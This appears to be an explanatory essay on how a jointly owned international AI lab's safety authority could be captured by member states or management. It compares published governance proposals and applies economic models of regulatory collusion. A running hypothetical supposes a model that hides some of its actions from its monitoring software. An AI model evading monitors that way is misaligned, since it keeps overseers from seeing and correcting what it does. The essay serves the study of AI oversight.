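# Protecting a joint AI lab's safety authority from its member states and from its management

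## Who could capture a joint AI lab's safety authority, and how?

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states own or govern together to develop advanced AI. It is usually compared to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern. Many people speak of a "CERN for AI", but some mean a public counterweight to commercial AI companies, and others mean a centre that would only test those companies' models. A joint lab would train its own models, so its owners would need someone to judge whether each training run and each release is safe enough. Several proposals give that job to a safety authority, a separate body within or beside the lab, sometimes with the power to stop the work.

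States have several reasons to consider a joint lab, and these have conflicting implications for safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that commercial developers may neglect the needs of poorer countries, and that states may hesitate to regulate AI while it promises them an edge over their rivals. Developing the most capable systems together could reduce this neglect. It might also give states a reason to accept common rules, though the paper presents that idea as more speculative. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from the research organisation Forethought, raises a further concern about concentration of power. If progress became fast enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could become a de facto world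 government. The notes favour a coalition of democracies over a single country in that position. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual output.

Some governments want a joint lab simply to catch up. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported that one aim is to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, and put the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. No joint lab therefore exists as of December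 2026, but EFAI may become one, depending on how much control its founding states keep. Private partners may also want some control, having pledged €800 million over five years to the non-profit venture, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

A government that joins mainly to prevent a catastrophe has reason to want a strict safety authority, while one that joins to close a gap with the leading companies has reason to want a fast one. Both could sit on the same council.

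Governments' joint statements have so far concentrated on controlling models that companies build. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the US, China, the UK, Japan and India had not signed. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

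The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They do not propose a joint lab. On 9 November, six states, including France, followed up with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to "credible, competent and independent" evaluation by third parties.

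In both documents, governments are outside the labs and ask for independent judgement of somebody else's product. A government that regulates a company may lose little when an evaluator delays a launch, but one that has paid for a fifth of a joint lab and expects early use of its models has something to lose from the delay.

### Three parties and what they want

The governing council, the lab's highest body, consists of representatives of the member states. Its members share an interest in avoiding a disaster for which they would all be blamed. They also want a return on their money, such as access to the models, contracts for their own firms, a place among the leading AI powers, and perhaps military uses that they would rather not discuss with the other members. The council is therefore seldom united. One state may press for a release that another fears, and a small member may be more afraid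 of the largest contributor than of the lab.

Management means the director and the senior staff, who run the lab and answer for its results. They need to deliver working models on schedule to keep the council's confidence and to retain researchers whom private companies want to hire. Most of them will care about safety, and some may know more about it than anyone in the safety authority. But a pause sets them back every week, and they never see the accidents it prevents.

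The safety authority's task is to stop dangerous work and let safe work through, but its members also have interests of their own. They want to keep their posts and influence, and they know that a missed danger could end their careers. An authority that answered to nobody might protect itself by refusing nearly everything, so few people would want to cut all its ties to the member states and management.

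### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting bias in the safety authority's judgements towards the interests of a party it should judge independently. One bad call is not capture, nor is a run of errors in both directions. Capture can make the authority too strict as well as too lenient. A member state whose national AI programme has fallen behind might want the joint lab to slow down, and an authority that raised alarms on that state's behalf would be just as captured as one that approved everything.

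Capture can happen through threats and favours, or through co-optation. Co-optation grows out of daily closeness, shared goals, careers and dependence on the lab's staff, often without explicit pressure. Testers who eat lunch with the engineers, rely on them to explain the code and hope to join their team next year may come to see a release date as their own deadline without being told to.

Member states or management capture the authority when they distort its findings. Legitimate direction openly sets the authority's mandate and the standard it applies to every case. Suppose the council has ruled that the lab may release a model only if the chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000, and the authority puts the chance for a new model at 1 in 500. The council could openly relax the limit for all future releases. That might be reckless, but how much risk to run is a political question,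 and states that own a lab have a fair claim to answer it. It is capture if a few members instead pressure the authority until it lowers its estimate to below 1 in 10,000 without new evidence.

Suppose the lab's engineers show that the testers ran the model with a safeguard switched off by mistake, and a repeat of the test lowers the estimated risk to 1 in 20,000. The authority is right to change its mind, even though management influenced it, and it needs this sort of help to do its work. A reasonable check is whether an outsider with the same evidence and no stake in the release would make the same correction. If the authority's staff accept an explanation mainly because they trust the colleague who gave it, management has begun to co-opt them.

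This distinction is hard to observe in practice. An authority that has approved 20 releases in a row may be captured, or it may oversee a careful lab, and its veto count is not enough to distinguish the two. Most of the evidence on real watchdogs has the same problem.

### Six levers

The six most important levers for influencing the safety authority are appointment, dismissal, budget, staffing, access to information and the power to override it. To see how each could work, suppose the lab wants to release a model in March. The authority's testers have found signs that the model hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it, and they ask for two more months.

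A member state or the lab's management could capture the safety authority by influencing who is appointed to head it, which can decide a dispute years before it starts. A member state could trade its vote on another matter for the appointment of someone from its own ministry who shares its wish to develop models quickly. Management could give the council a shortlist of people who have spent their careers in similar labs and regard odd behaviour in a new model as routine.

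The threat of dismissal often influences the safety authority's head even if no one is dismissed. A state could privately tell the head that it will oppose a second term if the March date slips. Management could build a case to the council that the head is incompetent or impossible to work with. If the lab's rules make the authority a department of the lab, management could remove the head directly.

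A safety authority needs both money and computing time, since testers must run a large model many thousands of times to catch behaviour that appears only occasionally. A member state could withhold its contribution to the authority after an unwelcome finding. Management could delay the authority's results by scheduling its own training runs ahead of the tests.

Member states and management could capture the authority through the staff below its leadership, who run the tests and write the first draft of every finding. A state could second officials who know that their next promotion depends on the ministry at home. Management could lend the authority engineers, or offer the authority's best testers better-paid jobs in the lab, until almost everyone who examines the model has worked for the team that built it or hopes to.

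The authority cannot judge safety without access to information. A member state could keep material about a model's military uses from foreign testers by classifying it. Management could, without lying, hand over a summary instead of the raw records, or an earlier version of the model. Bodies with no power to stop anything face this problem too. Ho and colleagues expected that an international project devoted purely to safety research could struggle to get enough access to models.

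The power to override takes effect after the authority has ruled. A state could gather enough council votes to set aside the two-month delay, perhaps by arguing that a rival country is about to release something similar. Management could invoke an emergency exception, or describe the release as a limited trial outside the authority's remit. An open override is more transparent than the other five levers because it leaves the authority's finding intact for everyone to read. But if overrides become common, the testers may start to ask only for delays they expect to win.

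Under many arrangements, the member states would be better placed to use appointment, dismissal, budget and override, which involve formal votes and leave a record. Management would be better placed to use staffing and information, which are part of the lab's daily work. These are only tendencies, because a lab's founding rules can give almost any of these powers to almost anyone.

### Does a lever ever disappear?

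The natural way to protect the safety authority from pressure is insulation, a rule that removes or weakens one party's influence over it. For example, a treaty might bar the council from dismissing the authority's head before the end of a term. But someone must still choose the head, pay the testers and give them the model. A sceptic could therefore argue that a structural fix transfers influence to someone else rather than eliminating it. If the council gives up appointments, then management, an outside academy of scientists or the authority's own sitting members must make them. If the states stop voting on the authority's budget and the lab pays for it out of general funds, the director who divides up those funds gains the influence the states lost.

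The claim that protecting the authority from one party exposes it to another has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, whatever protection the authority gains against the states it loses against management, and vice versa. In the weak form, every fix creates some new exposure, but this may be smaller than the old one and may be to a party with little interest in the lab's output. The difference matters a good deal in practice. For example, an academy of scientists might choose a poor head for the authority, but it would not be under pressure to release a model.

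The rival claim is that some fixes eliminate a means of pressure entirely. With a single, non-renewable eight-year term, nobody can offer reappointment in exchange for favors. A formula in the founding treaty could fix the authority's income for ten years, leaving no annual vote for anyone to exploit. Software could automatically copy every training record to the authority, so the testers never have to ask for it.

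Someone wrote the formula and someone maintains the software, so either could still be used to put pressure on the authority. The risk is greater with the software, which management's own engineers might run. States that fixed the authority's income years ago could not have known which model it would object to this spring, so they cannot have used the money to punish that objection. This suggests that a means of pressure has been removed when no party can use it in response to a particular finding. The eight-year term meets that test for reappointment, but it does less about what comes afterwards, because a head whose term is ending will need another job, and both the ministries and the lab have jobs to give.

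A single well-documented fix would refute the strong form of the sceptical claim if it reduced one side's influence over a watchdog without increasing the other's. The weak form could still be true despite many such cases, and for that form it is more useful to ask how large the new exposure is and who gains from it.

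## Where do published proposals put the safety authority?

Five published proposals help answer this question, but only three describe a joint lab, and none of those three assigns all six levers.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European lab that would also admit trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. A board of national politicians would govern the lab, with advice from two boards of independent experts. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an American-led alternative. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine founding states would own most of the project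 and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

The oldest of the five proposals, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is mainly of historical interest. It proposed a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and a ban on large training runs everywhere else.

The other two proposals are useful for comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would limit AI development without creating a lab. Its technical body would still do much of a safety authority's work. It would approve and pause training runs, and it would answer to the United States and China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a lab run by the US government alone, with an expert board whose decisions would bind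 the project.

| Lever | Petropoulos and colleagues | Forethought | Scher and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Politicians choose the first experts; executive director chooses the security director | No safety authority | US and China jointly choose the head | No rule | President and Senate, on the suggested model |
| Dismissal | Executive director can dismiss the security director; no rule for the experts | No rule; simple majority by default | US and China can jointly recall the head | No rule | No rule |
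| Budget | Funding for the lab as a whole | Funding for the project as a whole | US and China set it and pay it | Support from member states | No rule |
| Staffing | Independent experts; no staff of their own | Contractors build the models; no testers | Technical divisions, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Vetted scientists with non-compete clauses | Experts from outside the AI companies, plus audit and risk teams |
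| Information | Internal audits, partly public | No rule | All training code and data; copies of the model on request | Scientists work in separate compartments | Same access as on-site contractors |
| Override | Politicians make the final decision | Member states vote on deployment | Either state can veto | No rule | Board's decisions bind; President can also order a halt |

### Appointment and dismissal

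*Building CERN for AI* proposes two expert boards. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the lab keeps to its purpose. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to scale up and release, so it comes closest to a safety authority. The politicians would choose the first members of both boards. They would then fill seats on the Scaling and Deployment Board at staggered intervals, while members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors for the politicians to approve.

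The executive director would have no authority over either board but could appoint, overrule and dismiss the lab's director of security. Petropoulos and colleagues propose this because they want the head of the lab to be able to assemble a team. The director of security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would share responsibility for making sure that daily work follows the Safety and Security Framework, a set of rules that tightens safeguards as models become more capable. If both objected to a planned release, the executive director could replace the director of security before the release date. The board's experts would keep their seats, but they could only advise.

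Management would also have some influence over the rules. The Mission Alignment Board would draft a Responsible Governance Plan, which sets out in advance what extra oversight the lab will need once its models reach certain capabilities. One passage of the blueprint requires both the executive director and the politicians to approve this plan, but another mentions only the politicians. If the first passage is the intended one, the executive director could veto closer supervision of the lab.

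The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not create a joint lab, so there would be no lab management to interfere with the safety authority. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would appoint the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Council members would have to agree on appointment, renewal and recall, so neither state could fire the director-general alone, but either could block a second term.

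Hastings-Woodhouse borrows an appointment procedure from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. A president who wanted a compliant board would have to get it past several bodies with different interests. A joint lab has no senate, so its founders would have to create an equivalent.

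Even a careful procedure might select the wrong people, because AI safety lacks the fairly settled idea of expertise that nuclear safety has. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A state or a director who wanted quick approvals could therefore nominate distinguished researchers who had never thought much about the dangers, without breaking any rule.

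### Who would choose a safety head under Intelsat for AGI?

Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity, and the US would hold 52%. The other eight founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. New members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

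Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, so the US could block any of them but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders together would hold almost exactly that share.

Major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four founders could block one, however small their stakes. This would seriously constrain the US when it wanted to deploy a model, because deployment counts as a major decision.

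The note ends with a plain-English draft treaty that lists nine kinds of major decision, including which company to hire, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how to amend the treaty. The list leaves out appointing and dismissing officials, and a simple majority settles anything not listed, so the US could probably appoint or dismiss a safety head without another country's vote.

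The draft treaty contains no safety authority. It provides for an expert committee, but only to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. It defines a safe model partly as one that has undergone extensive testing, but doesn't say who would do the testing. The project would also follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. Adopting the policy would require two-thirds of the votes, but no body would check whether the contractor followed it.

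The draft treaty has a second gap, which may be an oversight. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. The US could therefore gain enough votes to make major decisions alone, because companies can buy part of the 23%, and the equity they buy carries no vote. Each point they buy reduces the total number of votes and so raises the American share. If *u* points carry no vote, the US has 52 / (100 − *u*) of the votes, which reaches two-thirds when *u* is 22.

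| Who holds the equity | Points with a vote | US share of votes | Can the US alone reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold everything, and all of it carries votes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries buy the whole 23%, but the reserved 10% carries no votes | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies buy 22 of the 23 open points | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| Nobody has yet bought any of the 23 open points | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
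| Nobody has bought any, and the reserved 10% carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The last two rows assume that unsold equity has no vote, which the plan does not settle. The plan also leaves unclear whether countries that receive part of the reserved 10% without joining could vote with it. If unsold equity has no vote, the US would have more than two-thirds of the votes on the project's first day. It would still need five other founders for a major decision if the founders' test were in place, but under the draft treaty as written, it could deploy a model or amend the treaty by itself. Forethought warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and this one would be easy to correct.

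The original Intelsat had a better rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the US held 60.1% of the votes in 1964, and fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Because the extra votes had to come from other members, the US could not have acted alone even if its share had grown. A similar rule for dismissing a safety head would prevent the largest member from removing that person alone. If the rule also covered appointments, the post could stay empty for months, which might not bother a state or contractor that wanted to move quickly.

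Intelsat's history also shows that management can be closely tied to a member state. The US government set up a private company, COMSAT, to manage the satellite system, and it did so until later agreements moved the job to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat for AGI might hire Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which are American or American-owned. If both the contractor and the US, the largest member, wanted the March release, a safety head could not turn to the US for protection from management.

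The voting arithmetic would be different in a lab without a dominant member. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies without the US and China. They expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and they doubt that any of these countries could sustain a frontier programme alone. If no member could pay for most of the lab, none would have an obvious claim to most of the votes. The safety head would then have to worry about coalitions of members, which take time to organise, rather than a single government.

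### The case for open political control

Petropoulos and colleagues would put national politicians in charge of their lab, rather than scientists, business leaders or European officials. They reason that AI is becoming political and even geopolitical, and they would rather acknowledge this than build "a politically neutral face" that invites "backdoor influence".

The argument assumes, plausibly, that governments that have paid billions of euros for a lab will try to influence its most important decisions whether or not they have a formal role. If they have seats on the board, they have to vote, and the public can hold them responsible for the result, whereas without seats they would exert their influence in private and voters would have little chance of finding out. The blueprint adds expert advisers partly so that the politicians do not have to rely on the lab's management and staff to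 understand a model.

The blueprint also recognises the danger of too much politics, citing political interference at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council. It warns that states with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. Its remedy is to confine politicians to high-level strategy and leave daily operations to the director, much as the European Space Agency does. This should keep ministers out of hiring and procurement, but not out of safety disputes, because releasing a powerful model is among the most strategic decisions a lab makes. Politicians would approve all significant decisions on scaling and release, so their involvement would be greatest when the experts had serious safety concerns.

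The lab's owners may fairly decide how much risk to accept, so their involvement is not always a flaw. There is a much weaker case for letting them openly control the assessment of how large the risk is. A government with a board seat can still call an expert privately, and the call may carry more weight if that government will soon vote on the expert's replacement.

Much therefore depends on whether the experts publish their finding before the politicians vote. A government that wants the release would then have to overrule them in public. Otherwise, it can press for a milder finding and claim to have followed expert advice. Under the blueprint, parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits would be public and protected from management's influence. The governance chapter has no equivalent rule for the Scaling and Deployment Board, which advises on the releases themselves. Petropoulos and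 colleagues favour public safety assessments in general, so such a rule would fit their design. They offer no evidence that open control reduces hidden influence, and the record of existing bodies that answer to member states is a better test of whether it does.

Two of the other proposals also match formal power to real power. Forethought gives the US a majority because the US dominates AI and would probably not join on worse terms. Scher and colleagues give the US and China control of their Executive Council for similar reasons. These arguments are about what powerful states would sign, which matters because a treaty they reject protects nobody. They don't show that the resulting body would judge risks well.

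### Money, staff and information

*Building CERN for AI* estimates that the lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The funding plan has no separate budget for either expert board. Each of the lab's directors would have support staff, but the paper mentions none for the boards, so their members might have to ask the lab's engineers to run their tests.

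The lab could also earn money by licensing its models to companies. Its proposed legal form, an EU partnership called a Joint Undertaking, allows the governing board to distribute profits among the members, so the politicians who approve a release could then vote to share the proceeds. Members of Intelsat for AGI would receive profits in proportion to their investment, which would give the US the largest financial interest in deployment as well as the most votes. The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues would have no product to sell. The members of the Executive Council would fund it and would have to agree on its budget, so either the US or China could hold up the funding after an unwelcome decision.

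That treaty has the strictest rule on information. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations, roughly a week of computing on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would have to hand over all the training code and give the technical body supervised access to all the data. If the developer withheld access, the technical body could refuse the run. Under such a rule, a joint lab's management would find it much harder to give testers a favorable summary instead of full access, because delaying the run would hurt management more than the testers.

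Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and personnel as on-site contractors have. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, so that no single manager could suppress one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

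The risk-monitoring team would only estimate the chance of catastrophe and would have no part in choosing research or approving models. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a 1983 report by the US National Research Council stopped short of separating staff in this way, because separation might inhibit communication. The proposal relies on frequent meetings, perhaps weekly, to keep the teams in touch.

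MAGIC's security rules would make an evaluator's work harder. Scientists would work in separate compartments, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and could not join similar AI projects after leaving. This last restriction would stop testers from seeking jobs at other labs, but it would also make them more dependent on the employer they were supposed to judge.

### Who can stop the work?

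Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making it easier to stop work than to restart it. Even junior technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The President could also order a halt, but only the board could decide to resume after a serious dispute. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before and after the main phase of training, before using a model internally, and before giving a model access to more systems or data. At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If the board could not agree, the work would stay stopped.

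The superintelligence treaty is less consistent. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing, so either country could prevent it from starting. Once a run was under way, the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. But each member of the Executive Council could veto its decisions. Read literally, the treaty would let one country keep a dangerous run going over the objections of the other country and the technical body.

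In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits on training immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. A joint lab could similarly allow a pause that takes effect at once and lapses unless the council confirms it. Such a lab would need an exemption from the treaty to do frontier work, since the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than it took to train models near the frontier in 2025.

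Neither of the expert boards in *Building CERN for AI* could stop the lab's work. If the executive director went ahead against their advice, they could complain to the politicians, but the lab would not have to wait for an answer. Intelsat for AGI would have strong means of stopping work, but nobody would have a mandate to use them for safety. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the model's weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. Forethought intends both measures to prevent the US from seizing the project. They appear in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty.

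### What each design leaves open

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that any organisation claiming it can stop a dangerous system should name the person who decides, give the date when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that outsiders can measure, and show that somebody has used or tested the stop. A proposed lab cannot yet supply dates or numbers, but its designers could specify which official holds the power to stop and how often the lab must rehearse using it. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, proposing a designated person to carry out pause requests and suggesting emergency drills.

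That proposal does not specify how board members could be removed, how long they would serve or who would set the board's budget. These omissions matter even within one government, because a President who could not overrule the board might still be able to replace its members. The board would also set the acceptable level of risk and judge whether a model met it. In a joint lab, the member states would probably want to set that level themselves.

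Petropoulos and colleagues leave the size of the politicians' supermajority to negotiation. They do not say on what grounds the politicians could remove an expert, or who would decide whether a release is significant enough to need the politicians' approval. If the executive director made that decision, management could avoid seeking approval by calling a release routine.

The superintelligence treaty lists no grounds for recalling the director-general. It allows the Executive Council to admit more states but does not specify how many, and each new member would bring another veto. MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues, has the largest gaps of any proposal that includes some form of safety check. It calls for the lab to stop building if it cannot prove its models safe, but does not specify who would judge the proof. It mentions a monitoring agency in passing and names no council, director or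 voting rule.

Intelsat for AGI does not include a safety authority. The project's founders would have to decide who tests the contractor's models, who pays the testers, and whether appointing or dismissing the head of the testers counts as a major decision. Under the draft treaty, the US could choose the first head alone.

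## Why would protection from one side weaken protection from the other?

A rule that stops the lab's director from dismissing the head of the safety authority does not by itself give the member states any new power. A sceptic who expects the rule to expose the authority to pressure from the states has to explain how the two kinds of pressure are connected. Economists have studied what people can offer a watchdog in return for silence, and how people with no right to make a decision can control it through what they know. Political scientists add that anyone who governs through others must often choose between competent people and obedient ones. None of this work is about AI labs, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

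### The inspector who reports too few faults

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a three-level hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In one example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number to the owner, who sees only that the pieces have arrived.

If the engineer and the worker cannot trade favours, the owner can get the truth cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie. The owner can then tie the worker's pay to the engineer's count. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer can report a low count, which raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the difference. In this example, no payment would get the owner useful information, so the owner would do better not to hire an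 engineer.

Tirole points out that this result is extreme. An owner who eventually learns something about the true quality of the pieces can tie the engineer's pay to it. A supervisor who bore the whole gain or loss from the work, and did not mind the risk, would have no reason to collude. Neither remedy would help a joint lab much, because the council might learn that a model was dangerous only after a serious accident, and no safety head could cover the losses from one.

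The worker could also pay the engineer not to take the sample. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) found that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing a large model is expensive, so a joint lab could not count on this result.

### What honesty has to pay

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (a 1988 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) applied the same idea to regulators. The supervisor is a regulatory agency that reports to the US Congress on a monopoly. The monopoly knows its own costs, and if they are low and Congress doesn't know it, the monopoly can keep some extra money. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It can show this to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

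The monopoly gains from the agency's silence and can offer part of that gain in return. Cash bribes are uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job with the firm, want to stay on good terms with people they know there, or appreciate a firm that does not criticise them in public. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense's warning that officers who controlled contractors too firmly might damage their chances of a second career.

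Favours are a wasteful way to pay someone. In the model, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the monopoly $(1 + λ), where λ reflects the legal risk, the officials' sense of public service and the effort of organising the favour. If the monopoly gains *G* from silence, the best offer it can make is worth *G* / (1 + λ) to the agency. Writing *k* for 1 / (1 + λ), the share of the gain that reaches the agency as favours, Congress gets an honest report only if

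reward for disclosure ≥ *k* × *G*.

Congress could raise the reward or try to lower *k*, but it can also lower *G*. The paper's main result is that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In the model, Congress does this by giving the monopoly a contract that covers more of its actual costs. The monopoly then has less to gain from hiding low costs, but it also tries less hard to cut costs.

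A joint lab could reduce management's stake by not paying the director a bonus for meeting the March release date. It could reduce the member states' stake by barring them from sharing profits, which the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would allow. These changes would probably slow the lab's work, and a state that wanted the model for strategic reasons would still want it.

In the main version of this model, nobody trades favours, because Congress pays just enough for honesty to make them pointless. Laffont and Tirole therefore expect visible attempts at capture to be a small part of the problem, with most of the harm coming from the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. A watchdog may therefore be under heavy pressure even if it has had no scandals.

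### Transferring a lever and abolishing one

In an example with invented numbers, a joint lab's safety authority has proof that a new model is dangerous. If it stays silent, the lab will release the model, and the release is worth 100 to management and 200 to one member state. The authority is a department of the lab, so management has many favours to offer and can pass on 30% of its gain. The state is less closely tied to the authority and can pass on only 10%. Management's best offer is therefore worth 30 to the authority, and the state's is worth 20.

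The lab's founders worry about management, so they move the authority under the governing council. Management's share falls to 0.1, but the state's rises from 0.1 to 0.3 because the state now helps decide the safety head's reappointment and budget. The founders could instead give the head a single long term and fix the authority's income in the treaty, so that neither party controls reappointment or money. In the example, that also cuts management's share to 0.1 but leaves the state's at 0.1.

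| Arrangement | Management's offer | State's offer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority inside management | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 50 |
| Authority moved under the council | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 70 |
| Neither party controls reappointment or money | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 30 |

Moving the authority under the council transfers a lever from management to the state. This protects the authority from management, as the founders intended, but the largest offer doubles from 30 to 60 because the state has more at stake. The last arrangement abolishes the lever, so management's offer falls by as much as before and the state's does not rise.

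Transferring a share of 0.2 from management to the state changes the combined offer by 0.2 times the difference between their stakes, here 0.2 × (200 − 100) = 20. If their stakes were equal, the combined offer would not change, and the authority would lose exactly as much protection as it gained. This is the strong form of the sceptical claim, and in this model it holds only when the stakes happen to be equal. If management had more at stake than the state, the transfer would make the authority safer overall.

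Founders who cannot abolish a lever should therefore give it to whoever has the smallest stake in the release. An academy of scientists with a stake of 5 and a share of 0.3, for example, could make an offer worth only 1.5. But someone else might use the academy to influence the safety authority. A state that funded most of the academy's research could ask for a favour in return, much as Laffont and Tirole describe firms influencing an agency through the politicians who oversee it.

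The example's result depends on the shares it assumes. Researchers have scored how independent regulators are, but those scores do not measure what fraction of a state's gain could reach a safety head. The example also assumes that moving the authority under the council lowers management's share. If the authority still depended on the lab's engineers for computing time and explanations, that share might stay close to 0.3, and the authority would face offers of 30 and 60.

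### Who decides when only one side understands the model?

Management may not need to offer anything to gain influence over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always reject a subordinate's proposal, but a superior who has had no time to study the alternatives will often accept it for fear of choosing something worse.

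In a joint lab, the safety authority could be the superior, with the right to stop a release, and management the subordinate that proposes one. The authority learns enough to judge for itself with probability *E*, and management knows which plan suits it best with probability *e*. Management's proposal then decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the authority learns enough to judge one model in five, and management knows which plan suits it best 95% of the time, then management has no vote but in effect makes 76% of the decisions.

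This trade-off depends on the authority and management wanting fairly similar things. In the main version of the theoretical model, an uninformed superior expects to do better by accepting a subordinate's proposal than by doing nothing. A safety authority that feared a catastrophe might instead refuse every AI model it did not understand. Its ignorance would then cause delay rather than capture by management, at least until the council lost patience.

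Aghion and Tirole also show why urgency favours the subordinate. Suppose the authority expects to secure 80% of a model's value, allowing for accidents, if it accepts management's plan unread. With each week of study, it loses that week's 80% but has a 10% chance of gaining the other 20% for the rest of the model's useful life. Ignoring interest rates, further study is worthwhile only while 0.1 × 0.2 × (weeks remaining) is greater than 0.8, that is, while more than 40 weeks remain. A model that will be obsolete in a year gets up to 12 weeks of study, and one that will be obsolete in nine months gets none.

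Overload has a similar effect, since a superior with too many projects cannot study each one. When there are several superiors, each may leave the investigating to the others, or the subordinate may play them off against one another, but superiors who distrust each other may investigate more carefully. A divided council could therefore weaken or strengthen oversight.

The same reasoning applies one level up, with the council as the superior and the safety authority as the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects the superior to step in more often puts less effort into finding things out. If the council regularly overruled the authority, its testers might investigate less, understand fewer models and accept more of management's proposals. Greater control by the states would then increase management's influence without anyone giving management more power.

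This is probably the best theoretical argument for a link between the two sides, but it assumes that the testers care mainly about getting their way. Testers who wanted an accurate finding on the public record might work just as hard even if they could be overridden.

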